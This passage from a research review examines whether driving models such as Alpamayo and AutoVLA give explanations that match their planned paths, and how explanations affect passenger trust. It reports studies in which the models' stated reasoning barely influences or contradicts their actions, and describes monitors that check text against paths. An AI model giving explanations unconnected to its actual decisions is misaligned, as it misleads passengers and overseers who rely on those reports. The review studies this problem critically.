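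ORION also braked more when Nguyen and colleagues gave it text it had written while braking elsewhere on the route. But shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had about twice the effect. The text influenced the path, but not through its meaning. ORION would have passed a test that only checked whether changing the text changes the path, even though a listener can learn nothing from its explanations about why it brakes.

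### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the text matched the path, without changing it. They took the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right and looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Stated direction matched the path | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
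| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |

ORION stated a direction too rarely for the researchers to draw a conclusion. For the two Alpamayo models, the text predicted whether the path went left or right about as well as a coin toss would. The researchers conclude that these models' statements of left and right are almost useless for predicting where their paths go.

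That conclusion depends on how they decided whether a path went left or right. They used the sideways position of the end of the path and describe no correction for bends in the road. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so at 10 metres per second its path is 64 metres long. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that follows its lane ends up about 4 metres to the right of where it would be if it had driven straight. If the model writes "nudge left" and plans a path that moves half a metre to the left within the lane, the path still ends about 3.5 metres to the right. This measure would count that as a mismatch, even though the path matches the explanation.

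If bends to the left and right are about equally common, the stated direction of a small nudge would match the car's path about half the time, which is what the study found for Alpamayo. This would affect AutoVLA less if it mostly described real turns. On DriveLM, its left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which fits turns better than nudges. It also stated a direction in fewer than half as many PhysicalAI-AV scenes as Alpamayo-1.5, perhaps because it didn't mention small movements. The results for the two Alpamayo models therefore don't establish whether the mismatches came from unfaithful text or curved roads.

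Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took account of the lanes in *Drive the Thoughts* and found a smaller mismatch. They warn that a curve can look like a lane change from a path's raw coordinates alone. They collected and hand-labelled 150 pairs of text and path that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in simulations reconstructed from real drives.

They first judged the text without looking at the path, and found 50 of the 150 statements unreliable. Most of these cited something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The text was least reliable where the model had to work out the lane layout. Only 16 of 42 statements about lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping to a lane. Of the 100 reliable statements, 26 did not match the path, which leaves 74 of the original 150 that were reliable and also matched the path.

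Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the pairs, and the figures cover all kinds of decisions, not just left and right. Still, they suggest that Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself less often than the KAIST comparison indicates. But a mismatch in about a quarter of the reliable statements would be a serious fault in a car that reads its reasoning aloud.

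AutoVLA has the opposite problem. Its text predicted very well whether its path would go left or right, but changing the decision in the text hardly changed the path. A common cause could explain both results. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the path. A passenger could use the sentence to anticipate the turn, but not to tell whether the model had detected a cyclist beside the car. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in ORION. Its text usually predicted correctly whether it would speed up or slow down, but the meaning of the text had no consistent influence on the path.

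### Changing what the cameras show

Researchers can also change the scene instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing model to erase objects that driving models had given as reasons for their decisions, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, from the camera images. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The driving models then wrote new reasoning and planned new paths.

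The new reasoning never described an erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models' text depends on what the cameras show. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The road was the same both times, so a bend can't explain the mismatch. The researchers inspected all the results by hand but don't report how often such mismatches occurred, so the test shows only that they happen.

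Cercola and colleagues studied a more dangerous mismatch, also in October 2026. They placed a stationary obstacle in the path of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5 and compared the result with the same scene without it. In 58.1% of the paths the model generated, the car would have entered the space the obstacle occupied.

A simple classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the model's internal representation of the images, whether an obstacle was present. The model often named the obstacle in its reasoning too, so the problem was not simply a failure to detect it. Cercola and colleagues call this a perception-action binding gap. The model contains information about the hazard and can produce a safe path, but the information has too little influence on the path.

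To show that the path generator could produce a safe path, researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position and steered it towards stopping in time, without retraining the model. The share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell to 14.5%. All the remaining failures occurred with the obstacle 8 metres away, where there was sometimes too little room to stop.

They also let the model plan repeatedly as it drove, so it could correct itself. In 24 simulated scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a car that stopped ahead. It slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them. With the added steering, it hit none.

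The text had little influence on braking in these experiments. When Cercola and colleagues swapped the reasoning between different real drives, the model's planned forward movement changed less than in any of their other tests. This may understate the text's influence, because two ordinary drives can easily produce similar decisions, and the researchers don't say that they chose texts with conflicting ones. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of texts calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99%, but the planned stopping point moved by only 0.41 metres. Most paths already came nearly to a stop at that distance, so they had little room to change. The researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle also changed the images.

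All the obstacles were simulated, because recordings of real driving contain very few cases in which a moving car still has to brake for something stationary in its way. When the researchers used real recordings, mostly with parked cars at the kerb, only 2.5% of paths entered an object's space. The 58.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often such a car would crash, but it does show how a true statement about the scene can mislead. A supervising driver who reads that the car will stop for the vehicle ahead has a reason not to brake, even though the car may not stop in time.

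### Training a model to match its words

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether better driving comes with better reasoning. It distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. On 200 scenes, a person compared the text of two Alpamayo models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later model often planned more accurate paths even when its reasoning was no better than the earlier model's, or was worse. Better driving is therefore not good evidence that the explanations have improved.

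The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies. The driving model it judges writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path. Pinocchio checks five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
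- whether the path fits the justification

The researchers trained Pinocchio on judgments by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had compared with those of four people on 100 examples. They then used Pinocchio's scores and the accuracy of the path to reward their own driving model during reinforcement learning.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany that were not in its training data, 61.4% of Pinocchio's outputs passed all five checks. The figure was 43.4% with ordinary training, which mainly rewards accurate paths, and 57.5% for the best alternative, a model rewarded according to how its reasoning compared with an expert's. Pinocchio's advantage came mostly from the two checks on the path, but its average path error was about 4% larger than with ordinary training.

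Gemini also judged these final results. Since Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's judgments, some of the gain may come from writing in a way that Gemini rates as consistent. A faithful explanation must be consistent, but consistency doesn't prove that it is faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. AutoVLA shows how this could happen, because its stated directions match its path but barely influence it.

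Training for consistency did little to improve how the model handled unexpected dangers. The researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images and checked whether each model recognised the hazard and responded because of it. Their model succeeded on about five images (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 on about three (4.6%), so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of about two images.

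A car could also check its explanations while driving. Yu and colleagues built a monitor in which a language model compares the text with the path and raises an alarm if they disagree. It worked better when it received the path's position relative to the lanes as well as its raw coordinates. Of the paths that did not match a reliable statement, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. The monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches, but it also raised many false alarms, and it can't catch a dangerous path that matches its description. A car could still use such a monitor to withhold an explanation that doesn't match its path.

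## Which features of an explanation change trust?

Passengers respond to the explanation they receive, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers have mostly studied this response with scripted explanations, either written in advance or produced from templates to fit the driving. Much of what designers expect from language models rests on these older experiments, which vary what an explanation says, when it comes, how it is worded and whether people see or hear it.

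### The action, the reason or both

In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated, partly automated car. Some drivers heard "how" messages about what the car was doing, some heard "why" messages about the reason, and some heard both. All the messages came before the car acted. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a "how" message with "The car is braking" and a "why" message with "Pedestrians ahead".

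According to *Look Who's Talking Now*'s summary of the experiment, drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason. Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the action, accepted the car more than drivers who heard nothing, and those who heard only the action accepted it less. But drivers who heard both drove most safely, and those who heard only the action drove least safely. Shen and colleagues add that hearing both increased negative feelings.

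A designer who chose a version by asking drivers how they felt would therefore not have chosen the safest one. One possible explanation is that drivers can already feel the car braking, so a message about it takes up attention without telling them what to look for. Adding the reason for braking tells them what to look for, but also gives them more to process.

Later papers often cite this experiment as evidence about trust, but their accounts conflict. Shen and colleagues write that giving the reason alone produced the highest trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* counts the experiment as a negative result in its introduction and a positive one in its discussion, but its table of findings lists no trust result for it. The experiment is more reliable as evidence about acceptance and driving than about trust.

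Shen and colleagues also asked 18 people to rank four wordings for each of 38 driving clips. The wordings either included a reason or left it out, and described the car in either the first person ("I'll slow down") or the third ("The car is about to slow down"). The rankings showed a statistically reliable preference in only 16 clips, and the researchers found nothing those clips had in common. The result gives no support for a single best wording, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest preference.

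### Purposes, causes and alternatives

An explanation can state a purpose ("The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross"), a cause ("The car stopped because pedestrians were crossing"), or a counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise ("If nobody had been crossing, the car would have kept going").

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of explanation. They showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Different questions prompted explanations based on the car's goal, what had influenced it, or changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, each judging 13 for a single scene.

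On a five-point scale, raters scored the purpose-based and causal explanations about 0.1 higher for quality than the counterfactual ones, according to the researchers' statistical model. For trust, the difference was about 0.04 for each, and the margin of error for purpose-based explanations included zero. Gyevnar and colleagues call the evidence for an effect on trust weak.

The trust question was unusual because it asked whether the explanation let people judge when to trust the car and when not to. This comes closer to measuring calibrated trust than a question about trust in general. But it measures whether people feel able to judge, and they could be wrong about that.

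References to the car's goals or intentions showed a clearer pattern. The more raters thought an explanation referred to these, the higher they rated both its quality and its help in judging when to trust the car, whichever question had prompted it. This is a correlation, and raters who liked an explanation may have given it high marks on everything. The ratings also did not differ when the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car instead of an ordinary one, so people seem quite willing to describe a driving system as having goals.

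This could encourage designers to have a language model explain the purpose of a car's actions, but a purpose can be hard to check. One of the highest-rated explanations, at 4.8 out of 5, was that the car wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians on the crossing safe. Without the mention of pedestrians, this explanation would fit almost any stop.

The low ratings for counterfactuals may partly reflect the question that prompted them, which called for changes to the scene but did not require the new actions to be sensible. One poorly rated answer was only that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people walking. Gyevnar and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people preferred counterfactual explanations of a simple program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Counterfactuals produced by rerunning the scene in a simulator, as in the AXIS method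 described earlier, may still help passengers.

### Explanations computed from causes

In an earlier paper, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers built a system called CEMA and tested the explanations it generated. To explain a manoeuvre, CEMA starts from a moment before the manoeuvre and simulates the scene 100 times, varying how the other vehicles behave. It then compares the runs in which the car makes the manoeuvre with those in which it doesn't.

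For a lane change like the one AXIS explained, CEMA finds both a purpose and a cause. The purpose is to shorten the journey, and the cause is that the vehicle ahead is slowing, which is when the car tends to change lanes. A program with fixed grammatical rules turns these findings into short sentences, such as "It will decrease the time to the goal".

In a survey, 200 people rated explanations from CEMA and explanations written by other people. Half answered trust questions before reading any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 higher among those who answered afterwards, with a standard error of 0.05, so the effect was small and only just statistically significant.

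It also provides little evidence about CEMA in particular. For each scene, participants read ten explanations drawn at random from a set of 30. CEMA had produced five of the 30, so on average fewer than two of the ten were its own. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly did report more trust, but they may have been more favourable to self-driving cars to begin with.

The quality ratings are more informative. On average, CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the human ones, which were the 25 that an earlier group of raters had liked best. When nothing marked which explanations were CEMA's, they scored 0.22 points higher. Plain sentences from a rule-based program can evidently satisfy people if the program has found relevant causes.

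### Before or after the car acts

*Look Who's Talking Now*, from 2019, tested timing directly. Each of its 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated level 4 car. Every drive included three unexpected events, and a neutral male voice delivered the messages:

| Condition | Example of a message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Seven seconds before the action | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
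| Within one second after the action | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Before the action, with a request for approval | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

Participants gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained itself before acting than in any of the other three conditions. But average trust across the two conditions in which the car only gave an explanation, before or after acting, was no higher than with no explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed reliably between conditions.

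Asking for approval did not raise trust ratings above those for the silent car, and participants considered the car less intelligent than when it announced its plan and carried it out. But when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they placed the car that asked for approval above the silent car and the one that explained itself afterwards. The researchers suggest that people may have meant something different by trust in the ranking than in the questionnaire, which asked about competence and reliability. Some of the requests were also odd. In one, the car asked whether it should pull over when a police car was approaching from behind with its siren on.

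*Look Who's Talking Now* cites two other experiments that fit the pattern. Forster and others found in 2017 that speech announcing the car's next action raised trust. Körber and others found in 2018 that explaining a takeover request afterwards did not raise trust.

There are two reasons for caution about the 2019 result. First, each condition had its own events, so participants met the oversized vehicle only when the car explained itself in advance, and the unclear lane markings only when it asked for approval. The events themselves could have affected trust if some made the car look more capable than others did. Second, the early messages combined a reason with a warning, and no condition gave a warning alone, so passengers may simply have liked knowing that the car was about to slow down. Drivers in the 2015 experiment heard about the action in advance and accepted the car less, which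 is some evidence against this explanation, but they had driving to do and the level 4 passengers did not.

### When people want an explanation

Seven seconds of notice is useful only if the passenger wants an explanation. Shen and colleagues showed the 38 clips without explanations to 18 participants, most of them college students. The participants imagined being passengers and rated how much they needed an explanation from 1 to 10.

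Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Participants also disagreed widely about the same clip, with a typical standard deviation of about 3 points. They agreed more about emergencies, such as a sudden brake, than about ordinary driving, such as a car gradually speeding up.

The researchers conclude that the need for an explanation depends on the situation and the person. Their correlations point that way but are weak:

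| Feature of the clip or participant | Correlation with need |
|---|---|
| Participant paid more attention to the clip | 0.19 |
| Near-crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |
| Participant is an aggressive driver | −0.14 |

The squared correlation for near-crashes shows that they are associated with about 3% of the variation. A car that spoke whenever it nearly crashed, changed lanes or slowed down would still often annoy some passengers and leave others wondering.

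Shen and colleagues then trained a network to predict from video when a passenger needs an explanation, using 1,103 clips that five people had annotated. They scored it by how well it ranked moments that needed an explanation above moments that didn't, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63 to 0.68, depending on how strong the need had to be for a moment to count, and did best when only the strongest needs counted. Their random baseline scored 0.54 to 0.58.

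Their evidence about trust is much weaker. They asked participants where they would sit in an ordinary car, in a self-driving car, and in a self-driving car that explains itself. Of those who changed seats once the imagined car could explain itself, 83.3% made a change that the researchers took as a sign of being more relaxed. With 18 participants in the group, that could be five out of six people. A move to the back seat is also ambiguous, because the researchers say people may choose it for comfort or because they think it is safer in a crash.

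### A reassuring tone

*The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested tone in an online experiment with 270 people. Each participant watched three simulated videos of the same situation, either following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. In one video, the car gave only its status or decision. In another, it also gave the reason in neutral language. In the third, it gave the same information in soothing, sympathetic words. Participants could hear each message and read it on the screen.

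Neutral and soothing explanations both increased trust and reduced perceived risk compared with the status message. On a five-point scale, perceived risk fell by 0.25 points with neutral wording and 0.34 with soothing wording, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Soothing wording made people feel better by 0.18 points more than neutral wording did. The researchers claim in their abstract that emotional explanations did better on several measures, but they report a reliable advantage over neutral wording only for how people felt, not for trust.

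Neither tone made people more willing to use a self-driving car. People were also about as satisfied with the status message as with either explanation. A short statement of what the car is doing may be enough for someone watching a video of about 20 seconds, with no control over the car and nothing at stake.

The statistical tests treated each person's three sets of ratings as if they came from three different people. This usually makes it harder to detect differences between tones, because it ignores how the same person responded to each. The analysis could have missed a small advantage for the soothing version. Even if it did, people can't learn what the car can handle from soothing words, such as the general reassurance in the draft instructions for Waymo's assistant.

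### Pictures and speech

A display can convey more information than speech in the same amount of time. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in *What and When to Explain?*, using mixed reality to add graphics to the view of passengers in cars on real roads. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. They appeared either constantly or only when the risk was high.

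Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without increasing mental effort, even though it didn't explain the car's actions. Kim and colleagues also suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, particularly when passengers have too much to take in.

This may be consistent with the 2015 experiment, in which hearing about the car's action without a reason did harm. Passengers can already feel the car brake, but a picture of what it perceives gives them new information, such as whether it has detected a cyclist. They can compare that picture with the road and may notice that the car has missed something, so more detail might lower trust when perception fails.

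*Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) compared speech with pictures in a less typical setting, where 41 people learned racing technique from an automated coach in a moving simulator. Participants drove, watched the coach drive four laps, and drove again. One group watched without explanations, a second heard where to position the car, and a third also heard why. The fourth heard the same reasons but saw the position as a green line on the track.

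Across all four groups, participants' trust in the coach rose by an average of about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in self-driving cars in general rose by 0.9. The gains did not differ reliably between groups, including the one that heard nothing. Watching a car handle a difficult track may be enough to raise trust. With ten or eleven people in each group, however, the experiment could have detected only a large additional effect of the explanations.

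Mental workload was lowest in the group with the green line (11.9) and highest in the group that heard everything (14.2), but these differences were not statistically significant either. In interviews, people who heard everything also described the amount of information as overwhelming, while those with the green line did not. Listeners told to "move to the left edge" had to guess how far to go, which a line on the track shows at once. The same amount of speech would probably overload a taxi passenger less than it did Kaufman and colleagues' participants, because a passenger has less to learn than a racing driver.

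### From scripts to generated text

The findings about timing, tone and form should carry over to generated explanations that resemble the scripts, because passengers would hear much the same words. If a language model produced "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." seven seconds in advance, there would be little reason to expect passengers to react differently from those in the 2019 experiment.

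The scripts were also correct, because the researchers had programmed the events. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, they told participants that the car could drive safely on its own, and it handled every event sensibly, so any increase in trust was deserved. The experiment could not show whether the same messages would make people trust a car that was about to fail, which is how explanations A and B differ in the invented example of 100 situations. This question matters more for language models because their explanations may be unfaithful.

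The CEMA researchers considered comparing their system with ChatGPT, but found ChatGPT's explanations very inconsistent and only sometimes correct. They published this in 2024, and newer models may well do better.

Most of the spoken scripts were short as well. The message about the oversized vehicle has six words and takes two to three seconds to say at a normal pace. The 11-second explanation from Braoui and colleagues' simulated taxi would end four seconds after the braking started, even if it began seven seconds before. Designers can tell a model to be brief, but raters in the 2025 study by Gyevnar and colleagues preferred longer explanations, which they could read without hurrying. A model trained on such ratings could learn to give explanations that are too long for use in a moving car.

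In studies that used scripted explanations, every participant in a condition heard the same script, so researchers could attribute a difference in trust to the feature they had changed. A language model may change the length, tone and level of detail at once, and may give two passengers different reasons for the same stop. Experimenters who test a language model therefore need to record what each person heard and check whether it was true.

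That variation could also be useful, since people disagree so much about when they need an explanation and ask more kinds of questions than a script could cover. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025), 17 people each watched six driving videos and typed questions to the car, while a researcher secretly answered for it. They asked more than 300 questions. Some asked about the car's status, some disputed its decisions after a crash or near-crash, and others asked how such cars work in general.

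In a second study, Molaei and colleagues measured understanding instead of trust. They gave 83 people a fixed written explanation, answers to their own questions, both, or neither. People who received both understood the car's decisions better than those who received only answers or nothing. The fixed text seems to have helped, perhaps because people need to know something about a decision before they can ask a useful question about it.

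## Do explanations written by a language model raise passengers' trust?

Few researchers have measured people's trust after giving them explanations written by a language model. Braoui and colleagues judged their simulated taxi's explanations themselves, and Gyevnár and colleagues had another language model rate how trustworthy AXIS's explanations were. Two studies measured people's trust before and after they received generated explanations, and trust rose in both. Neither study had a comparison group, so a scripted message or a second encounter with the system might have raised trust just as much.

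### A simulated ride with GPT-4

*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a real ride. Participants sat in front of three screens showing a passenger's view of a simulated drive while OpenAI's GPT-4 explained what the car was doing. The driving system sent GPT-4 data about the surroundings and the car's speed, braking and changes of direction.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to stay silent while the car drove steadily, to announce ordinary manoeuvres ("Turn right ahead"), and to add a reason only when something sudden happened ("Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait"). Passengers could also ask it questions aloud, such as where they were. A display showed the explanations as text, along with a map and a bird's-eye view of the car and nearby road users.

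The 20 volunteers were university students aged 18 to 35 who were already comfortable with automated driving. Each took three five-minute drives without explanations: one in sunshine, one in rain and snow, and one in which a pedestrian suddenly appeared. At least 24 hours later, they repeated the drives with the full system switched on. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each session. One dropped out, leaving 19.

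Luo and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or lower as distrust and reported that it fell from 47.4% to 14.2%. They published only percentages, but the number of people behind each one is easy to work out. Nine people out of 19 is 47.4%. No number of people out of 19 comes to 14.2%, since two would be 10.5% and three would be 15.8%. Two out of 14 is 14.3%, and all the other percentages from the second session fit 14 people as well:

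| Trust rating | Without explanations (19 people) | With explanations (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (10.5%) | 0 |
| 2 | 4 (21.1%) | 1 (7.1%) |
| 3 | 3 (15.8%) | 1 (7.1%) |
| 4 | 9 (47.4%) | 9 (64.3%) |
| 5 | 1 (5.3%) | 3 (21.4%) |

Five people therefore seem to be missing from the second set of ratings, and Luo and colleagues do not mention them. The number who trusted the car (a rating of 4 or 5) went from 10 out of 19 to 12 out of 14. If none of the missing five trusted the car, the second figure would be 12 out of 19, only two more than before, and if all five did, it would be 17 out of 19. The lower figure is plausible because people who disliked the system may have been less willing to finish the second questionnaire.

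The paper's other headline figures are hard to match to its data. Luo and colleagues report that average trust rose by over 8%, but in the table above the average rating rises from 3.16 to 4.00, or 27%. They also report a rise of over 30% in ordinary driving conditions. That fits the overall ratings, where the share who trusted the car rose from 53% to 86%, but in their separate results for ordinary driving the rise is only 12 percentage points.

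Those separate results measure the share of people who trusted the language model's explanations, not the car. Nobody had heard any explanations in the first session, so the figure from that session shows only whether people expected to trust them. The share rose in all three driving conditions, and it rose most in poor visibility, from 68.4% to 92.9%. But that is 13 of 19 people in the first session and 13 of 14 in the later one. If the five missing people didn't trust the explanations, the number who did stayed the same in poor visibility and fell in the other two conditions.

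The bird's-eye view did worse in poor visibility than people had expected. The number who trusted it in those conditions fell from 14 out of 19 to 7 out of 14, and it would have fallen even if the five people missing from the second count had all trusted it.

Even with complete data, the order of the sessions would make the result hard to interpret. Everyone rode without explanations first, so by the second session they had already seen how the car handled the snow and the pedestrian. Trust can grow with experience alone, as it did among the drivers with adaptive cruise control and the people who watched the racing coach without explanations. Luo and colleagues needed either a group that repeated the drives without explanations or a random order of sessions.

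They also switched on the voice, text, map and bird's-eye view together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. When they asked the 14 people what would increase trust, 9 to 11 chose the language model and the bird's-eye view together, depending on the driving conditions, and only 2 to 4 chose the language model alone. These answers are opinions about what works, and people often judge that badly.

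The two announcements quoted above are so short that a simple template could have produced them. The system needed a language model only to answer questions, and Luo and colleagues do not report how many questions passengers asked. Their experiment may mostly have tested whether people like a car that speaks and shows them a map.

### Reading what a model wrote

Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, measured trust without giving participants a ride. Forty-five people with at least five years of driving experience filled in a 19-item questionnaire about trust in automation. They then looked at pictures and videos of three incidents: a car swerving around an overturned truck, a loose tyre causing another car to roll over, and a collision on a snowy road. They described each incident and suggested at least two ways to respond. Finally, they read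 what a system built on GPT-4 had written about the same incidents and filled in the questionnaire again.

The average score rose from 50.70 to 59.97. If the score is the sum of 19 answers on a scale of 1 to 5, the average answer rose from about 2.7 to 3.2, from just below the midpoint to just above it. This is a fairly large change for a trust study and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the first questionnaire measured trust in a system that participants hadn't seen in action. Some items were about how familiar the system was and how well people understood it, and reading almost any sensible output would raise those scores. The study could have tested whether GPT-4's writing made any difference by giving a second group descriptions written by an experienced driver but attributed to the same system.

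The writing task may have helped too. Two experts rated the similarity between the system's descriptions and the participants' at 4.20 out of 5 on average. Someone who has just written that a truck is blocking the road has a good reason to approve of a system that writes the same thing. A passenger whose car brakes for something hidden behind a van has no description of their own to compare with the car's.

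GPT-4 described each scene and recommended what a driver should do, such as slowing down and turning on the hazard lights, but it didn't explain anything a car had done. The participants' answers are therefore better evidence of whether they would trust GPT-4 as an adviser than of whether they would trust a car whose actions it explained.

*UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model of the same name that describes the main danger in a driving video and draws a box around it. Twenty-five licensed drivers, aged 20 to 32, saw its explanations of 30 difficult scenes side by side with those of an older language model, Video-LLaMA. For each scene, they picked the more useful explanation, the more accurate one, and the one from the AI they would trust more in their own car.

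They chose UniDrive for trust 82.0% of the time and Video-LLaMA 12.9% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. UniDrive's lead was smaller for accuracy (76.8% to 18.8%) and usefulness (74.7% to 20.0%). The two texts were placed in random positions so that their order would not favor either model.

A preference, however, doesn't show how much people trust either option. Someone could choose UniDrive in all 30 scenes and still refuse to ride in a car that used it. Every option also came with an explanation, and none of the explanations were written by a person. The 82.0% is good evidence that some generated explanations seem more trustworthy than others, but not that explanations raise trust in a car.

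An experiment outside driving suggests that a language model's explanations might raise trust by making people feel they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visualisations meant to show how an AI system works, both with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised trust ratings by about 0.26 points. People's feeling that they understood the visualisations better statistically accounted for about 0.24 points of this rise, and the remainder was indistinguishable from zero.

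This analysis can't prove that the feeling of understanding caused the trust, because the same people reported both at the same time. If the feeling did cause the trust, a merely plausible explanation of why a car braked could raise trust as much as one that gives the actual reason.

### The same model with a friendlier manner

A designer can change how a language model talks by adding a sentence to its instructions. Guo, Burke and Griggs (2025), in *Exploring human-SAV interaction using large language models*, tested the effect of such instructions on people's impressions of a shared driverless car. Fifty people, mostly young and highly educated, typed messages to four versions of the car in random order. All four used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and only the instructions differed:

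- The standard version managed the trip, including the route, temperature and music.
- The ownership version also tried to make users feel that the car was their own.
- The persona version took on a personality that the participant had chosen, which could be friendly, cool or sassy.
- The combined version did both.

The combined version seemed the most human. People who used it agreed more than those who used the standard version that the car had emotions (an average of 3.64 against 2.80) and the power to make its own decisions (4.48 against 3.78). A persona alone raised ratings of the car's personality and emotions. The effects were small by the usual statistical standards. The instructions about ownership did not reliably make people feel more like owners, and no version reliably raised ratings of the service above the others.

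Guo and colleagues did not measure trust, and the conversations were about requests such as reclining the seat, not about why a car had braked. But people became more inclined to believe that the car made its own decisions, although there was no car and the model behind the text was the same. This matters for experiments on explanations because the friendly style of a generated explanation could by itself change what passengers believe about the driving system.

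A friendly style can also raise trust directly, at least in conversations with chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. People trusted a chatbot more when it was warm, when it was competent, and when it showed that it understood their point of view. Warmth and this kind of empathy had stronger effects in conversations about personal matters, such as relationship advice, than in those about objective topics.

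A car's reason for braking is closer to an objective topic, so warmth may matter less there. This would fit the scripted experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which soothing explanations did not reliably raise trust more than neutral ones. But comparing a chatty language model with a terse script still varies both the warmth and the author of the explanation.

### Separating the model from the voice

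To find out what a language model adds, researchers need to compare it with more than silence. Suppose the same passengers take four drives in random order and hear the same voice whenever the car speaks. On each drive, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Drive | What the passenger hears | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 3.2 |
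| Empty explanation | "The car is adjusting its speed as required." | 3.6 |
| Scripted explanation | "Braking for a pedestrian ahead." | 3.9 |
| Generated explanation | A sentence written by the language model | 4.0 |

Trust was 0.8 points higher in the generated drive than in the silent one, a gain about as large as the one in *What's Happening*. The other two drives show that 0.4 points of the gain came from hearing a voice at all, 0.3 from hearing a reason, and only 0.1 from having a language model write it. A researcher who ran only the silent and generated drives might credit the language model with the whole gain.

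The empty explanation matters because speech may affect trust whatever its content. According to the review of earlier research in *When2Talk* (2026), speech output can increase trust and make a system seem more usable and more human. But in *Look Who's Talking Now*, explanations given after the car acted did not increase trust. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the effect in each experiment.

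The scripted and generated explanations should also contain about the same amount of information. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) compared three amounts of information in a highly automated car, with both sighted and visually impaired participants. Average trust was 3.10 with the least information, 3.97 with a medium amount and 3.94 with the most. If a researcher compared a script that only announced braking with a generated sentence that also mentioned the pedestrian and the traffic light, a similar gain in trust could come from the extra facts, which an engineer could have written into the script.

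Matching the language model's explanations to scripted ones removes the model's ability to answer questions and adapt to the passenger. A car maker may reasonably want to know whether a complete conversational system earns more trust than a complete scripted one, even if the two differ in many ways. Such a test can support a decision to use the conversational system, but it can't show which part of the system earned the trust, so the result might not hold if the maker changed the voice or shortened the answers.

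*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant drove with no agent, with a scripted agent and with an agent that used GPT-4 to hold a conversation. The drives included hazardous events, and the researchers compared participants' trust in the two agents. But the participants drove the car themselves, at automation level 0, so their trust in an agent was not trust in a driving system. The researchers also designed the GPT-4 agent to show empathy, so any advantage over the scripted agent could come from its warmth, its ability to converse or what it said.

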